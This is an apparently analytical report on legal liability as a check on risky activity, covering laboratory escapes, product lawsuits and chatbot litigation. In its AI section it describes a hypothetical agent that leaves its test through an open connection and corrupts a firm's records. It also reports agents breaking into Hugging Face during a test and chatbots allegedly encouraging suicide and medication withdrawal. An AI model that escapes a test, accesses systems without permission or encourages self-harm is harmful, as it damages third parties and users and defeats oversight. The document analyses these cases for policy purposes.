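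The maker could try to keep the supplier by paying it more, and in this example an extra $200,000 a year would be enough. But this works only if the supplier trusts its own estimate of the risk. Galasso and Luo argue that large suppliers are most likely to withdraw when the size and probability of the harm are hard to predict, and when many of their customers are small companies that would go bankrupt if sued. A supplier that can't rule out losing hundreds of millions of dollars has little reason to negotiate over a sale worth $100,000.

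DuPont appears on both sides of this comparison. In 1984, it expected to lose between $100m and $200m a year in profits if it gave up PFOA, and the people it was harming did not know. Six years later, jaw-implant patients knew who had supplied the material, and the business at stake was small. DuPont kept using PFOA, which was more harmful, and stopped supplying material for other companies' heart patients. Its response to the threat of damages depended on how much it stood to gain and whether anyone could trace the harm, and had little to do with how much harm there was.

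| Who faced the claims | Could they reduce the harm? | What they had at stake | Effect of liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas oil and gas operators with bonds | Yes, by plugging wells and drilling safely | Their whole business | Moderating; the weakest left |
| Parents of polluting subsidiaries before *Bestfoods* | Yes, by paying for cleaner equipment | Large cleanup bills | Moderating |
| DuPont as a user of PFOA | Yes, with an incinerator | Large profits now, damages decades later | Idle |
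| Device makers in mass lawsuits | Yes, by redesigning the device | A main line of business | Moderating, after a pause |
| Suppliers of implant materials | Hardly at all | Small sales, very large claims | Close to halting |
| Makers of childhood vaccines before 1986 | Partly | Small sales, very large claims | Close to halting |

Liability led companies to make safer products when the company that would pay could also reduce the danger, earned enough from the product to justify the effort, and expected to pay soon. It drove companies away from products that earned them little profit and whose risks they could do little about. It had no effect when the company could expect to pay decades later, if ever.

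Who pays for harm matters as much as how much they pay. Galasso and Luo describe work by Eric Helland and colleagues on state laws that moved liability from doctors to drug companies. These laws leave doctors freer to prescribe, but a company that charges the same price nationwide cannot raise it in one small state to cover the lawsuits there. Helland and colleagues argue that sales of a potentially harmful drug will then rise in that state, even though its law has become stricter for the manufacturer.

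The implants case also strengthens the argument for compulsory insurance. Vitek's patients turned to DuPont because Vitek could not pay. If Vitek had held enough insurance, they would have had much less reason to sue its suppliers, and heart valve makers might have kept their own suppliers. The 1998 Act protected suppliers without requiring implant makers to hold more insurance, so it revived the industry partly by leaving some future patients with nobody to sue. A legislature could protect suppliers and also require makers to insure, so that patients would claim against the company that designs the product.

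Even when liability leaves companies in business, it can discourage them from making safer products. Under a negligence rule, a company usually has a good defence if it followed industry custom, but not if it tried something new. Gideon Parchomovsky and Alex Stein have argued that this discourages inventions that would be safer than the customary product. Viscusi found a similar bias in an experiment with judges, who preferred a familiar product with known dangers to a new one that was less dangerous on average but had more uncertain risks. An AI company that developed an unusual method of controlling its agents could face the same problem in court.

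### From frequent harms to rare catastrophes

Texas insurers could use an operator's record to estimate what its wells would cost to clean up. Nobody has a comparable record for laboratory-made pandemics, and the potential losses are far larger. The $10bn loss from the illustrative laboratory escape equals the cost of plugging about 55,000 wells at $180,000 each. A bond that covers most of the damage an oil operator could cause would cover almost none of the damage a laboratory could cause.

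Lost output is also harder to replace in research than in oil production. When a small operator in Texas gave up a good lease, a larger company could pump the same oil. If a laboratory drops an experiment, a safer laboratory may take it over, but so may one in a country where nobody can sue. If nobody else thinks of the question, the finding may never be made. Counts of patents and product approvals are a poor measure of such losses, since much university research leads to neither.

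Of the cases here, implant materials come closest to dangerous virology. A university earns only a small part of its income from experiments on transmissible influenza, but an escape could cost it everything it owns. Its lawyers may know almost nothing about the work and have no reliable estimate of the odds of an escape. On the figures used earlier, a university with $500m in assets would expect to lose only $0.5m a year through strict liability and would keep a project worth $2.5m to it. Officials who distrusted that estimate might react as the polymer suppliers did and close down harmless virology along with the dangerous kind. A clear legal definition of the experiments that carry strict liability would reduce this danger, because the university could give up those experiments and keep the rest.

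Frontier AI developers have more in common with the device makers. Their models are their main business, so they are unlikely to abandon it over a lawsuit they can afford, and they are the ones who can change how a model behaves. Liability could therefore make them more careful about harms that appear quickly and that victims can trace, such as an AI agent breaking into a computer system. Suppliers may respond differently. Galasso and Luo name AI and robotics as fields in which large suppliers might withdraw, because start-ups matter there and may be unable to pay for the harm they cause. A cloud company that rents computers to thousands of customers could refuse to serve a small safety laboratory that tests dangerous models, for the same reason chemical companies stopped selling to the makers of heart valves.

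## Who paid after accidents in biological research

Few laboratory accidents have led to lawsuits, so nobody can measure the effect of liability on laboratories as Boomhower did for oil wells. The evidence consists of individual cases, and two of the best documented come from Pirbright in Surrey, where scientists have studied dangerous animal diseases for more than fifty years.

### Two escapes at Pirbright

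Around the start of 1960, foot-and-mouth virus imported from Africa allegedly escaped from a Pirbright laboratory and infected cattle, according to Insurance Times' *Many businesses directly affected cannot claim compensation*. The disease spreads quickly among cattle, sheep and pigs, and the markets in Guildford and Farnham had to close. The auctioneers sued the laboratory for their lost business.

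The auctioneers' barrister argued that the laboratory should have foreseen their loss and taken precautions against it. In *Weller v Foot and Mouth Disease Research Institute* (1966), Mr Justice Widgery pointed out that the same argument would cover almost every business in a farming area, including hauliers with no animals to carry and merchants with nobody to buy their cattle feed. He ruled against the auctioneers. *Weller & Co. v. Foot and Mouth Disease Research Institute* (1965), in Lloyd's Law Reports, lists a risk of direct injury to a person or property as essential to the duty of care, and the auctioneers owned no cattle. Widgery also confined the strict liability rule in *Rylands v Fletcher* to direct consequences.

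The virus escaped again in 2007. By then the publicly funded Institute for Animal Health shared the site with Merial, a vaccine company with yearly sales of more than $2bn. The Health and Safety Executive (2007), Britain's workplace safety regulator, thought waste water containing live virus had probably leaked from damaged drains into the soil. Vehicles then probably carried the virus towards a nearby farm. Anderson (2008), in *Foot and Mouth Disease 2007*, the official review, counted eight infected premises and 2,160 slaughtered animals. The outbreak cost the environment department, Defra, an estimated £47m and the livestock industry £100m.

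Surrey County Council considered prosecuting both organisations for breaching their licences. The strain suggested that the virus came from Pirbright, but the two laboratories there shared drains, and Farmers Weekly's *No prosecutions over foot-and-mouth outbreak* reports that the council could not prove which was responsible. In May 2008 the council announced that it would prosecute neither (BBC News, *Labs escape outbreak prosecution*, 2008). A conviction would have achieved little anyway, because the maximum fine was £5,000 and the outbreak had cost £147m.

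Farquhar and colleagues are mostly right to use Pirbright as an example of an accident whose costs fell on governments, farmers and consumers, but some farmers did make the laboratories pay. Fourteen farmers sued, seven of whom had lost animals in the cull. According to the judgment on legal costs, Tugendhat (2009), *D Pride & Partners v Institute for Animal Health & Ors*, the Institute and Merial offered to compensate these seven as if they had already won. No defendant admitted liability, and each thought that any fault lay with one of the others. But the two laboratories made the offer jointly, so the farmers did not need to show whose virus it was. In February 2009 the laboratories paid everything the seven had claimed. The farmers still had to pay most of the laboratories' legal costs, because they had turned down an equally good offer the previous summer.

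The other seven had lost no animals. Their losses came from the government's ban on moving livestock, which left them feeding animals they would otherwise have sold. Tugendhat dismissed their claims without a trial. For that decision he assumed that the laboratories' negligence had caused the outbreak, so better evidence of negligence would not have helped these farmers. He later ordered the claimants to pay £820,000 as a first instalment of the defendants' costs.

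### The rule against recovering purely economic loss

A purely economic loss is a financial loss that does not result from injury to the claimant or damage to their property. English courts generally refuse to award damages for it in negligence cases. The standard illustration is *Spartan Steel v Martin* (1972), in which contractors cut the power cable to a steelworks. The Court of Appeal awarded the company £368 for metal damaged in the furnace and £400 for the lost profit on that metal, but refused £1,767 for four further melts it could not carry out while the power was off. These figures come from the text of the judgment on judy.legal.

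The farmers tried to avoid the rule by arguing that their animals had suffered physically, because pigs that cannot go to slaughter on time grow too fat and lose value. Old Square Chambers' *D Pride & Partners v. Institute for Animal Health* (2009), a summary by the chambers whose barristers represented the Institute, explains that Tugendhat thought this might count as physical damage. But he rejected the claim because the harm came from the government's restrictions and not directly from the virus. The farmers' claims in nuisance and under the strict liability rule in *Rylands v Fletcher* failed for the same reason.

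This rule matters a lot in an epidemic, because most of the cost can come from efforts to stop the disease. If the 2,160 slaughtered animals were worth £1,000 each, they account for about £2m of the industry's £100m loss. That average is invented, but it is generous because more than half the animals were pigs.

The rule can also change whether a laboratory takes precautions. Suppose $9bn of the $10bn harm from the illustrative laboratory's escape comes from closed shops and cancelled journeys, and only $1bn is compensation for illness and death. The $1m precaution still saves society $8m a year, but it reduces the damages the laboratory expects to pay by only $0.8m. A laboratory that considers only its own costs will not take the precaution, even if it is strictly liable and has plenty of money.

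There are good reasons for the rule. Without it, a single lapse could expose a laboratory to claims from every farmer, haulier and slaughterhouse in the country, and no insurer could estimate the total. Some of these losses are also offset by other people's gains, as when buyers who cannot reach one market go to another. This happens less under a national movement ban, which stops sales everywhere.

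Without the rule, the Institute would still have lacked the money to compensate the industry in full. Its budget for 2007–08 was £30.9m, most of it public money, and the industry lost more than three times that amount. Merial could have paid more than the Institute. A legislature that wanted laboratories to bear more of the cost of an epidemic would have to specify which economic losses they are liable for and require them to insure against those losses, as Farquhar and colleagues propose.

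### Licences did more than the lawsuits

Defra had licensed both organisations at Pirbright and was responsible for holding them to account, but it had not tested the drainage pipes. It also provided 43 per cent of the Institute's funding there and bought vaccines from Merial. Anderson reports that Defra's inspector knew live virus was probably entering the drains but trusted a final chemical treatment to kill it. Senior officials did not know about the problem.

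After the outbreak Merial stopped production, and the government required drain repairs as a condition of a new licence. Merial restarted in November 2007. Within two weeks a faulty valve released live virus into the drains again, but this time the repaired system contained it. The Institute said nobody had told it Merial was producing vaccine again, although the licence required the two to share such information. The government suspended the licence until February 2008.

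This is unusually direct evidence that a restraint worked. The same kind of accident happened twice at the same site, and the precaution that officials demanded after the first accident stopped the second from becoming an outbreak. This happened long before Tugendhat heard the farmers' case. Research at the Institute also continued. Defra said that public funding would continue, and the safety regulator had found no reason to close the laboratories as long as they followed strict procedures. The new buildings are weaker evidence, because the government was already planning to rebuild the site before the outbreak.

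The Health and Safety Executive took over inspection and enforcement from Defra and the local councils. In 2014 it prosecuted the Institute, by then called the Pirbright Institute, for containment failures during experiments. According to Agriland, the Institute pleaded guilty to eight breaches and had to pay a £22,350 fine and £50,000 in costs. 6 Pump Court's *Pascal Bates prosecutes Pirbright Institute for foot and mouth disease controls failures* (2014) calls this the first prosecution under the rules introduced in 2008.

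No virus escaped in these incidents. The prosecution considered after the 2007 outbreak could not begin, whereas this one succeeded because the breaches concerned the Institute's own procedures and nobody had to trace an infection. But The Pirbright Institute says it reported the breaches itself as soon as it knew of them. Other laboratories might conclude from this case that it is safer not to report breaches, as Farquhar and colleagues feared.

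### Smallpox in Birmingham

In August 1978 Janet Parker, a medical photographer at the University of Birmingham, caught smallpox. She worked one floor above a laboratory where Henry Bedson studied the virus. She died in September, the last person known to have died of the disease, and Bedson killed himself while she was ill.

An official inquiry led by the microbiologist Reginald Shooter concluded that the virus had come from Bedson's laboratory. The inquiry thought the most likely route was air moving through a service duct, but it could not exclude personal contact or contaminated equipment. The Health and Safety Executive prosecuted the university under workplace safety law. The defence disputed the duct theory, and magistrates acquitted the university in 1979. Parker's union claimed damages, and her husband received £25,000 in 1981.

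The number of laboratories officially holding smallpox virus fell from more than seventy in the mid-1970s to two by the mid-1980s, one in the United States and one in the Soviet Union. The World Health Organization (WHO) had been pressing laboratories to destroy or hand over their stocks as it eradicated the disease, and fewer than twenty still had the virus when Parker fell ill. Her death strengthened the WHO's argument, and governments did not wait for a court to decide how she had caught the disease, so the decline should not be credited to the prosecution.

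Bedson's laboratory was due to close at the end of 1978 as part of this reduction. Shooter found that Bedson had increased his work with the virus to finish before then, so a deadline meant to improve safety may have made the laboratory more dangerous in its last months.

### Experimental rice in the American food supply

Liability had far more effect after an escape of genetically modified rice. A company that Bayer later bought had tested a herbicide-resistant variety in American fields between 1998 and 2001. In August 2006 the US government announced that traces of the variety, which no regulator had approved for sale, had turned up in ordinary long-grain rice. There was no evidence that it harmed anyone who ate it, but Japan and the European Union restricted imports, prices fell, and thousands of farmers sued Bayer.

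The US Department of Agriculture investigated for more than a year without establishing how the rice had spread, and it took no enforcement action. Farmers who sued could still show whose rice it was, because the inserted gene traced it to one company's trials. Bayer argued that the farmers' losses were purely economic, but a federal judge in Missouri let the negligence claims go to juries. After several juries found against it, Bayer agreed in 2011 to pay rice farmers in five states up to $750m.

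Most of that money compensated for lost sales, a kind of loss the Pirbright farmers could not recover. American courts have a similar rule on economic loss, but the rice farmers could show physical harm because their crops and fields were contaminated. A shopkeeper who closed during an epidemic would find it much harder to qualify for the same exception.

Field trials of modified crops continued. A 2014 report from the Department of Agriculture shows that authorised releases peaked at 1,194 in 2002 and averaged about 800 a year afterwards. Most of the fall came before anyone discovered the rice, and neither the lawsuits nor the settlement halted such research in general. Trials of rice may still have declined, and Bayer never sold its modified rice to American growers. The totals also do not show whether companies isolated their test plots better, though the $750m settlement gave them a strong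 reason to.

### A death in a gene therapy trial

Jesse Gelsinger was eighteen when he joined a trial at the University of Pennsylvania in 1999. He had an inherited liver disorder that he controlled with diet and drugs. Researchers injected him with a modified cold virus carrying a working copy of the gene he lacked, and he died four days later from a severe immune reaction.

Gelsinger's family sued in 2000 and settled within a few months for an undisclosed sum. Causation was easier to establish than in the other cases because he fell ill within hours of a recorded injection. The family could also point to earlier side effects that the researchers had failed to tell him about. However, Gelsinger had agreed to take part, so his case is closer to a claim by a patient than to one by a bystander.

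The federal government stopped the university's gene therapy trials in early 2000. In 2005 the university and a children's hospital in Washington each paid just over $500,000 to settle government allegations that researchers had made false statements about the study. Neither institution admitted wrongdoing. James Wilson, who had led the research institute, agreed not to lead clinical trials until 2010, and two colleagues accepted shorter restrictions.

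The *Journal of Gene Medicine*'s database of gene therapy trials worldwide lists roughly 115 new trials in 1999, just under 100 in 2000 and about 115 again by 2006. Part of this moderate fall has another explanation, since children in a French gene therapy trial developed leukaemia from 2002 onwards. Wilson's laboratory later developed a different family of viral carriers, which provoke weaker immune reactions and are now in wide use.

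Researchers also seem to have become more careful after Gelsinger's death. When NIH asked others working with similar viruses for their records, it learned of more than 600 serious adverse events that they had not reported promptly. Many had ignored an existing duty to report. But the death brought lawsuits, federal sanctions and bad publicity at almost the same time, so it is impossible to say how much of the later change came from the threat of damages.

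### Prion infections in France

Prions are misfolded proteins that destroy the brain, and no treatment exists for the diseases they cause. In 2010 Émilie Jaumain, a laboratory technician at France's national agricultural research institute, was cleaning equipment when forceps pierced her gloves and thumb. Her first symptoms appeared in 2017. She died in 2019, aged 33, of variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, the human form of mad cow disease.

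Her family filed a criminal complaint, and a criminal inquiry followed. The institute's head accepted that the accident at work had probably caused her illness. Government inspectors found at least 17 accidents in ten years among the roughly 100 people who worked with prions in French laboratories.

In July 2021, eleven years after Jaumain's injury, five French public research bodies suspended all their work on prions because a second person, a retired worker from another of the institute's laboratories, had developed Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease. They announced a three-month moratorium and later extended it. The moratorium covered careful laboratories as well as careless ones.

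That delay is also the main weakness of liability for such diseases. A manager choosing gloves in 2010 would have had to worry about an infection that might not cause symptoms until after he retired. DuPont's executives faced a similar delay, but they had a regular income from the pollution. Cut-resistant gloves cost so little that the prospect of even a small, distant payment should have justified buying them. Inspectors who counted needle pricks and cuts each year would have had 17 warnings to act on without waiting for a death.

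### Missouri's judgment against China

In April 2020 the state of Missouri sued China, its ruling party and several Chinese institutions, including the Wuhan Institute of Virology, over Covid-19. Nobody has established where the pandemic began. Many virologists think the virus passed from animals to people at or near a market in Wuhan. Others, including some American intelligence agencies, think a laboratory accident is more likely. China has not released information that might settle the question.

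American courts never had to decide whether COVID-19 came from a laboratory accident. The Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act lets people sue a foreign state only in limited circumstances, such as disputes over its commercial activities. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that this immunity blocked Missouri's claims that China had let the virus spread. The court let Missouri pursue one claim, that China had hoarded masks and other protective equipment while hiding the danger.

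China did not appear in court to contest Missouri's lawsuit, so in March 2025 a judge entered a default judgment for about $24bn. Most of that sum comes from a rule that triples damages in competition cases. The judgment compensates Missouri for an unfair trade in masks and does not address laboratory safety, so it gives virologists in Wuhan no reason to work more safely.

A judgment against a foreign state is also hard to collect, because the state's property is largely immune, apart from assets it uses for business in the United States. A Chinese company's farmland does not belong to the Chinese state merely because the company is Chinese. The US government could more easily penalise EcoHealth Alliance, the American group that had passed research money to the Wuhan institute, because it could exclude the group from federal funding without proving where the pandemic began.

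### What defeated the claims

| Case | What the defendants paid | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Auctioneers in *Weller* | Nothing | Type of loss |
| Pirbright farmers with culled animals | Everything claimed | None, after a joint offer |
| Pirbright farmers under the movement ban | Nothing | Type of loss |
| Prosecution over Pirbright, 2007 | Never began | Proof of which laboratory |
| Prosecution over smallpox in Birmingham | Acquittal; £25,000 in a separate claim | Proof of the route |
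| Farmers against Bayer | Up to $750m | None that succeeded |
| Gelsinger's family | Undisclosed settlement | None that succeeded |
| Missouri against China | $24bn awarded by default | Immunity, then collection |

Liability worked best for people with a direct injury and a clear link to a defendant who could pay. Prosecutors did worse than private claimants after the same accidents, partly because they had to prove a crime and partly because a defendant can end a civil case by paying. A defendant's inability to pay decided none of these cases, but that is because the courts had already excluded the largest losses. Claims for deaths and injuries from a laboratory-made pandemic would exhaust a university's assets even if no business sued for lost income.

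Legislatures could remove some of these obstacles by making laboratories that share a site jointly liable for whatever escapes from it, and by requiring each laboratory to keep genetic records of its strains. Those records would allow an escaped virus to be traced to its source, as the inserted gene did for Bayer's rice. Legislatures have much less power over foreign states' immunity from lawsuits. Congress could permit more lawsuits against those states, but it could not make them pay, and other countries could respond by allowing lawsuits against American government laboratories.

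## How courts and legislatures assign liability for AI

Most people who sued over laboratory accidents had to prove negligence. Someone injured by a chatbot can also rely on product liability, which makes the seller of a defective product pay for the injuries it causes. In the United States, a claimant can usually establish a design defect by showing that the maker could reasonably have used a safer design. The defendant must normally have sold or distributed the product, so a product claim is hard to bring over a model that a company is still testing on its own computers.

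### An agent that leaves its test

In the earlier example, an AI company's agent found an open connection during a test and corrupted a billing firm's records. Suppose the firm spends $400,000 restoring them and loses $3m of business while its servers are down. A hospital also cancels a patient's operation because the records wrongly show she is uninsured, and her condition worsens.

| Claim | What the billing firm must prove | Main difficulty |
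|---|---|---|
| Product liability | The company sold or distributed a defective product | The company had not released the model |
| Negligence | The company failed to take reasonable care and caused damage that the law recognises | The losses may count as purely economic |
| Computer-intrusion law | The company intentionally accessed the firm's computers without permission | Nobody at the company wanted the agent to break in |
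| Abnormally dangerous activity | The test was an uncommon activity with a highly significant risk of physical harm despite reasonable care | Corrupted records may not be physical harm |

Negligence is the firm's most promising claim. A routine check would have found the open connection, and the company would struggle to argue that a break-in was unforeseeable after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test in July 2026. But American courts disagree about whether corrupting data counts as property damage. If the court decides that it does, the firm can recover the $400,000 and probably the business it lost as a result. If not, the firm may recover nothing, like the Pirbright farmers whose animals never caught the virus.

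The main American law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, lets victims sue if they lose at least $5,000 in a year. But it generally requires intentional access, and it excludes claims for negligently designed software. If a company's AI agent escaped and accessed a firm's systems, the firm could argue that the company is responsible for the agent's intentions, as an employer is for an employee's, but a court would first have to accept that a program can have intentions. The firm would have a better case if agents had escaped through the same connection before and the company's engineers had left it open to see what would happen.

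The patient's injury is physical, so the dispute over economic loss does not arise. She would still have to show that the company should have foreseen this kind of injury, and the company would blame the hospital for cancelling the operation without checking.

### Chatbots as products

Courts have long hesitated to treat information as a product. In 1991, a federal appeals court rejected a product liability claim by two people who had eaten poisonous mushrooms after consulting an encyclopedia, reasoning that strict liability for ideas would inhibit authors and publishers. But courts had treated aeronautical charts as products because pilots use them much like compasses. A chatbot produces written information, as an encyclopedia does, but people rely on it as a tool, as pilots rely on charts.

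Megan Garcia sued Google and Character Technologies, the company behind the chatbot app Character.ai, in 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Disney strikes $20-million deal for Character.ai's assets* (2026), he felt he had fallen in love with a chatbot named after a *Game of Thrones* character. Garcia alleged that Character Technologies neither alerted her nor offered help when he expressed suicidal thoughts.

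In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway ruled in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* that the company's app was a product for claims about defects in the app itself rather than ideas or expressions within it. A failure to check users' ages could therefore be a defect. She also let Garcia pursue Google as a component supplier, which gave the family a second defendant with far more money, as DuPont had been for patients with failed jaw implants.

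Character and Google agreed to settle the case and several others in early 2026. RTTNews' *Character.ai Files For Chapter 11 Bankruptcy* (2026) reports five settled cases. The families received settlements without having to prove at trial that a chatbot caused a death. But no appeals court reviewed Conway's ruling, and other judges are free to disagree with it.

The parents of Adam Raine, who died at 16, filed a similar lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in August 2025. They allege that ChatGPT was a defective product that gave their son instructions for suicide. According to Thubron's *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*, the company replied that he had broken its terms of service, which forbid users to seek advice about self-harm. News outlets had reported no verdict or settlement in *Raine v. OpenAI* by early December 2026.

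The misuse defence is weak if the misuse was foreseeable, and OpenAI must have expected some distressed teenagers to ignore its terms. A ban on discussing suicide is also a poor precaution if the chatbot continues the discussion anyway. OpenAI's argument about causation is more serious. OpenAI says Raine told ChatGPT that his suicidal thoughts began at 11, years before he used it, and that people he trusted had ignored his requests for help. A jury could accept this and still conclude that the chatbot made his death more likely, but it would have very little evidence for deciding by how much.

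The parents of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old engineer with epilepsy, are suing OpenAI for wrongful death. They allege that ChatGPT planned her withdrawal from her medication over about 25 days, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*. OpenAI's published rules for its models do not let users override the ban on reproducing copyrighted text, but they give less weight to the guidance on medical advice. The parents argue from these rules that a safer design was available, because the company knew how to impose a firm limit and could have done so here.

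In the terms of the Hand formula, the parents argue that the burden of the precaution was small. The engineering may have been cheap, but the burden also includes the useful answers that patients would lose. OpenAI says more than 300 million people ask ChatGPT about health every week. A rule against planning a patient's withdrawal from a prescribed drug would block far fewer of these answers than a ban on discussing medicines, so it is the better alternative for the parents to propose.

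Most of these claims come from the families of users, but Suzanne Adams's estate has a claim closer to a bystander's. Her son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, killed her and then himself in August 2025, and both estates allege that ChatGPT had fed his delusions about her. OpenAI asked a federal judge to dismiss the son's case because the mother's was already in state court. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that the judge refused in April 2026, without deciding whether the chatbot caused either death, because each death raises a separate question of causation.

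### Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI and Altman

On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI over the safety of ChatGPT. IBTimes Australia's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* lists ten counts. Four allege deceptive or unfair trade practices, and the rest cover negligence, product liability, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance. The state is also conducting a criminal investigation, which began after prosecutors read conversations between ChatGPT and the gunman in the 2025 Florida State University shooting, according to the Florida Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*.

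Tom's Hardware's *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT* reports Florida's claim that OpenAI cut the safety evaluation of its GPT-4o model to one week to launch it before a Google product. If a jury penalised the company for that, developers would have a reason to test for longer. A product lawsuit can therefore influence research done before a release, though it would not compensate anyone harmed during testing.

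Florida wants to hold Altman personally liable. An executive is normally liable only for wrongs in which he took part, so the state must connect him to particular decisions about safety. Altman has reserved the right to argue that Florida's courts have no authority over him. If such claims succeed, they could deter the people who set release schedules, even when the damages would be too small to matter much to the company. The deterrent would be weaker if the company had promised to cover the executive's losses or had bought insurance for him.

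OpenAI moved the case to federal court, but a federal judge sent it back to state court in September (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). The state court must now deal with the claims and Altman's objection. Florida has also asked for an order barring OpenAI from developing models without outside guardrails, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*.

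Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, note that each state filed separately, but the lawsuits share lawyers and long passages of text. The states accuse OpenAI of promoting ChatGPT as safe even though its design endangered children and other vulnerable people, according to Taylor, Friedman and Matelis (2026), in *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*.

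A state seeking penalties for deceptive marketing need not prove that a chatbot caused a particular death, which is the hardest part of the families' cases. Penalties can also be imposed for each violation. Tom's Hardware reports that a New Mexico jury found 75,000 violations by Meta and imposed the maximum of $5,000 for each, a total of $375m. Florida's maximum for a wilful violation is $10,000, so the same number of violations would cost OpenAI up to $750m. That is less than 0.1% of investors' $852bn valuation of the company in March 2026, so an order to change the product might matter more than the money.

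### Free speech and Section 230

Character argued in *Garcia* that the First Amendment's protection of free speech covers what its chatbots write and its users' right to read it. American courts had earlier rejected claims by parents who blamed suicides on an Ozzy Osbourne song and on the game Dungeons & Dragons. The best argument for this defence is that companies facing damages for what their chatbots write will suppress harmless conversations along with dangerous ones.

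Conway let Character invoke its users' rights but was not prepared to hold, at that early stage, that a language model's output was speech. The settlement left the question open. OpenAI now faces the same dispute in a lawsuit over the Florida State University shooting. According to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*, a victim's widow has told a federal court that the company cannot use the First Amendment to avoid responsibility for allegedly helping the gunman plan the attack.

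Claimants can partly avoid the defence by suing over features such as missing age checks. It is harder to avoid when the alleged defect is that the chatbot encouraged someone, because the chatbot's words are the only evidence of encouragement. The defence would be much stronger for a virologist sued over a published paper, since she wrote it to communicate findings. It would hardly help the company whose agent corrupted the billing records.

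Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 gives online services a separate immunity. A court may not treat a service as the "publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided, so a person defamed in a social media post normally has to sue the post's author. A chatbot company could argue that this immunity covers its model's output because the model draws on other people's writing and responds to users' prompts. Character could add that users designed many of its characters.

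Section 230's immunity does not cover anyone who is responsible even in part for creating the information. A chatbot composes sentences that neither the user nor the writers of its training text supplied, so its maker has a weak argument for immunity. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote Section 230, have said that it does not protect generative AI. Character did not rely on it when asking Judge Conway to dismiss Garcia's claims. A company whose product only quotes other websites would have a better argument.

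### What the defendants changed

Character began restricting open-ended chats for under-18s in October 2025 and later ended them altogether. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, a month after the Raines sued. It also stopped ChatGPT from discussing suicide with under-18s, though Thubron reports that the company relaxed some other mental health restrictions a month later.

These precautions have gaps. According to Tom's Hardware, Florida alleges that the parental controls work only if the family chooses to link its accounts, and that the free version of ChatGPT has no age gate. A teenager who hides his chatbot use from his parents is unlikely to agree to link accounts.

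OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from its consumer app on 13 February 2026. Critics had called the model too agreeable, and many of the lawsuits concern it. But OpenAI said only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day, so the company lost little by withdrawing it and might have done so without the lawsuits.

Character's ban is better evidence that liability made a company more careful, because the company gave up a whole group of customers. But regulators were also putting pressure on both companies at the time. The Los Angeles Times reports that the lawsuits also prompted California politicians to pass new chatbot bills, so part of the lawsuits' effect came through legislation. The new restrictions don't prove that fewer people were harmed. To show that, the companies would have to publish how often dangerous conversations took place before and after the changes, including among teenagers who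 lied about their age.

### Character.ai's bankruptcy

Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* quotes the company's chief executive, Colin Adams, blaming "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds." If the lawsuits had destroyed the company, this would be a case of liability halting a business.

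The accounts suggest they were at most a contributing cause. The company earned $5.3m in August and had an operating loss of between $8m and $9m a month, according to Adams's sworn declaration to the court, cited in Rijo (2026), *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales*. It spent $56.1m on computing from January to August, or about $7m a month, according to Business Today's *Character.AI bankruptcy explained*. Computing alone therefore cost more than the company earned even in its best month.

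Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, reports that Character.ai's filings blamed enormous legal costs but also described a business that was unsustainable even without them. Lawsuits could still have hastened the bankruptcy. A start-up that loses money every month depends on investors, and Rijo reports that lawsuits and regulators frightened them away. The loss of younger users may also have reduced revenue, although advertising and subscription income had both grown by August.

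Character.ai's chatbot service may outlast the company. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company says that a new firm called Smirks and Pangs will keep the app running but will not receive the accounts of under-18s. CNA's *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash* reports that the sale was awaiting a judge's approval, with a hearing due on 7 December. If the sale goes ahead, only adults will keep access to the chatbots, an outcome closer to moderating the service than to halting it.

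The bankruptcy is stronger evidence of the judgment-proof problem. The app's cash price and the $20m from Disney for a technology licence total $44.7m, which anyone with an unpaid claim must share with the other creditors. Business Today reports that Disney has offered jobs to 66 Character employees and plans to pay them a total of $60m a year. Their skills were among the company's most valuable assets, but claimants can't collect anything from what Disney pays them. Bankruptcy normally suspends private lawsuits against the bankrupt company but not those against other defendants, so it matters who else is sued. The Kentucky Attorney General's Office's *Complaint* also names Character's founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, as defendants.

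### New liability statutes

Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in 2025. The bill would classify AI systems as products nationwide, so families would not depend on other judges agreeing with Conway. They could sue a developer over unreasonable design, inadequate warnings, a broken promise about the product or an unreasonably dangerous defect. A company that used someone else's model could be liable as a developer if it substantially changed the model or deliberately misused it. The bill would also stop developers from using contracts to take away users' right to sue. States could keep stronger protections.

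California has made a smaller change. Since January 2026, a company that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot defend itself by claiming that the system caused the harm autonomously. In the hypothetical case, the AI company could not escape liability by arguing that the agent found the open connection by itself. It could still argue that nobody could have foreseen the break-in, or that the billing firm's poor security contributed to the damage. The billing firm would still have to prove negligence, because the law does not create a new claim.

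The European Union has gone further for released products. Its revised Product Liability Directive, which member states had to put into national law by 9 December 2026, expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not negligence. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. They can also presume a defect or causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely, if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. The directive covers medically recognised psychological harm as well as physical injury.

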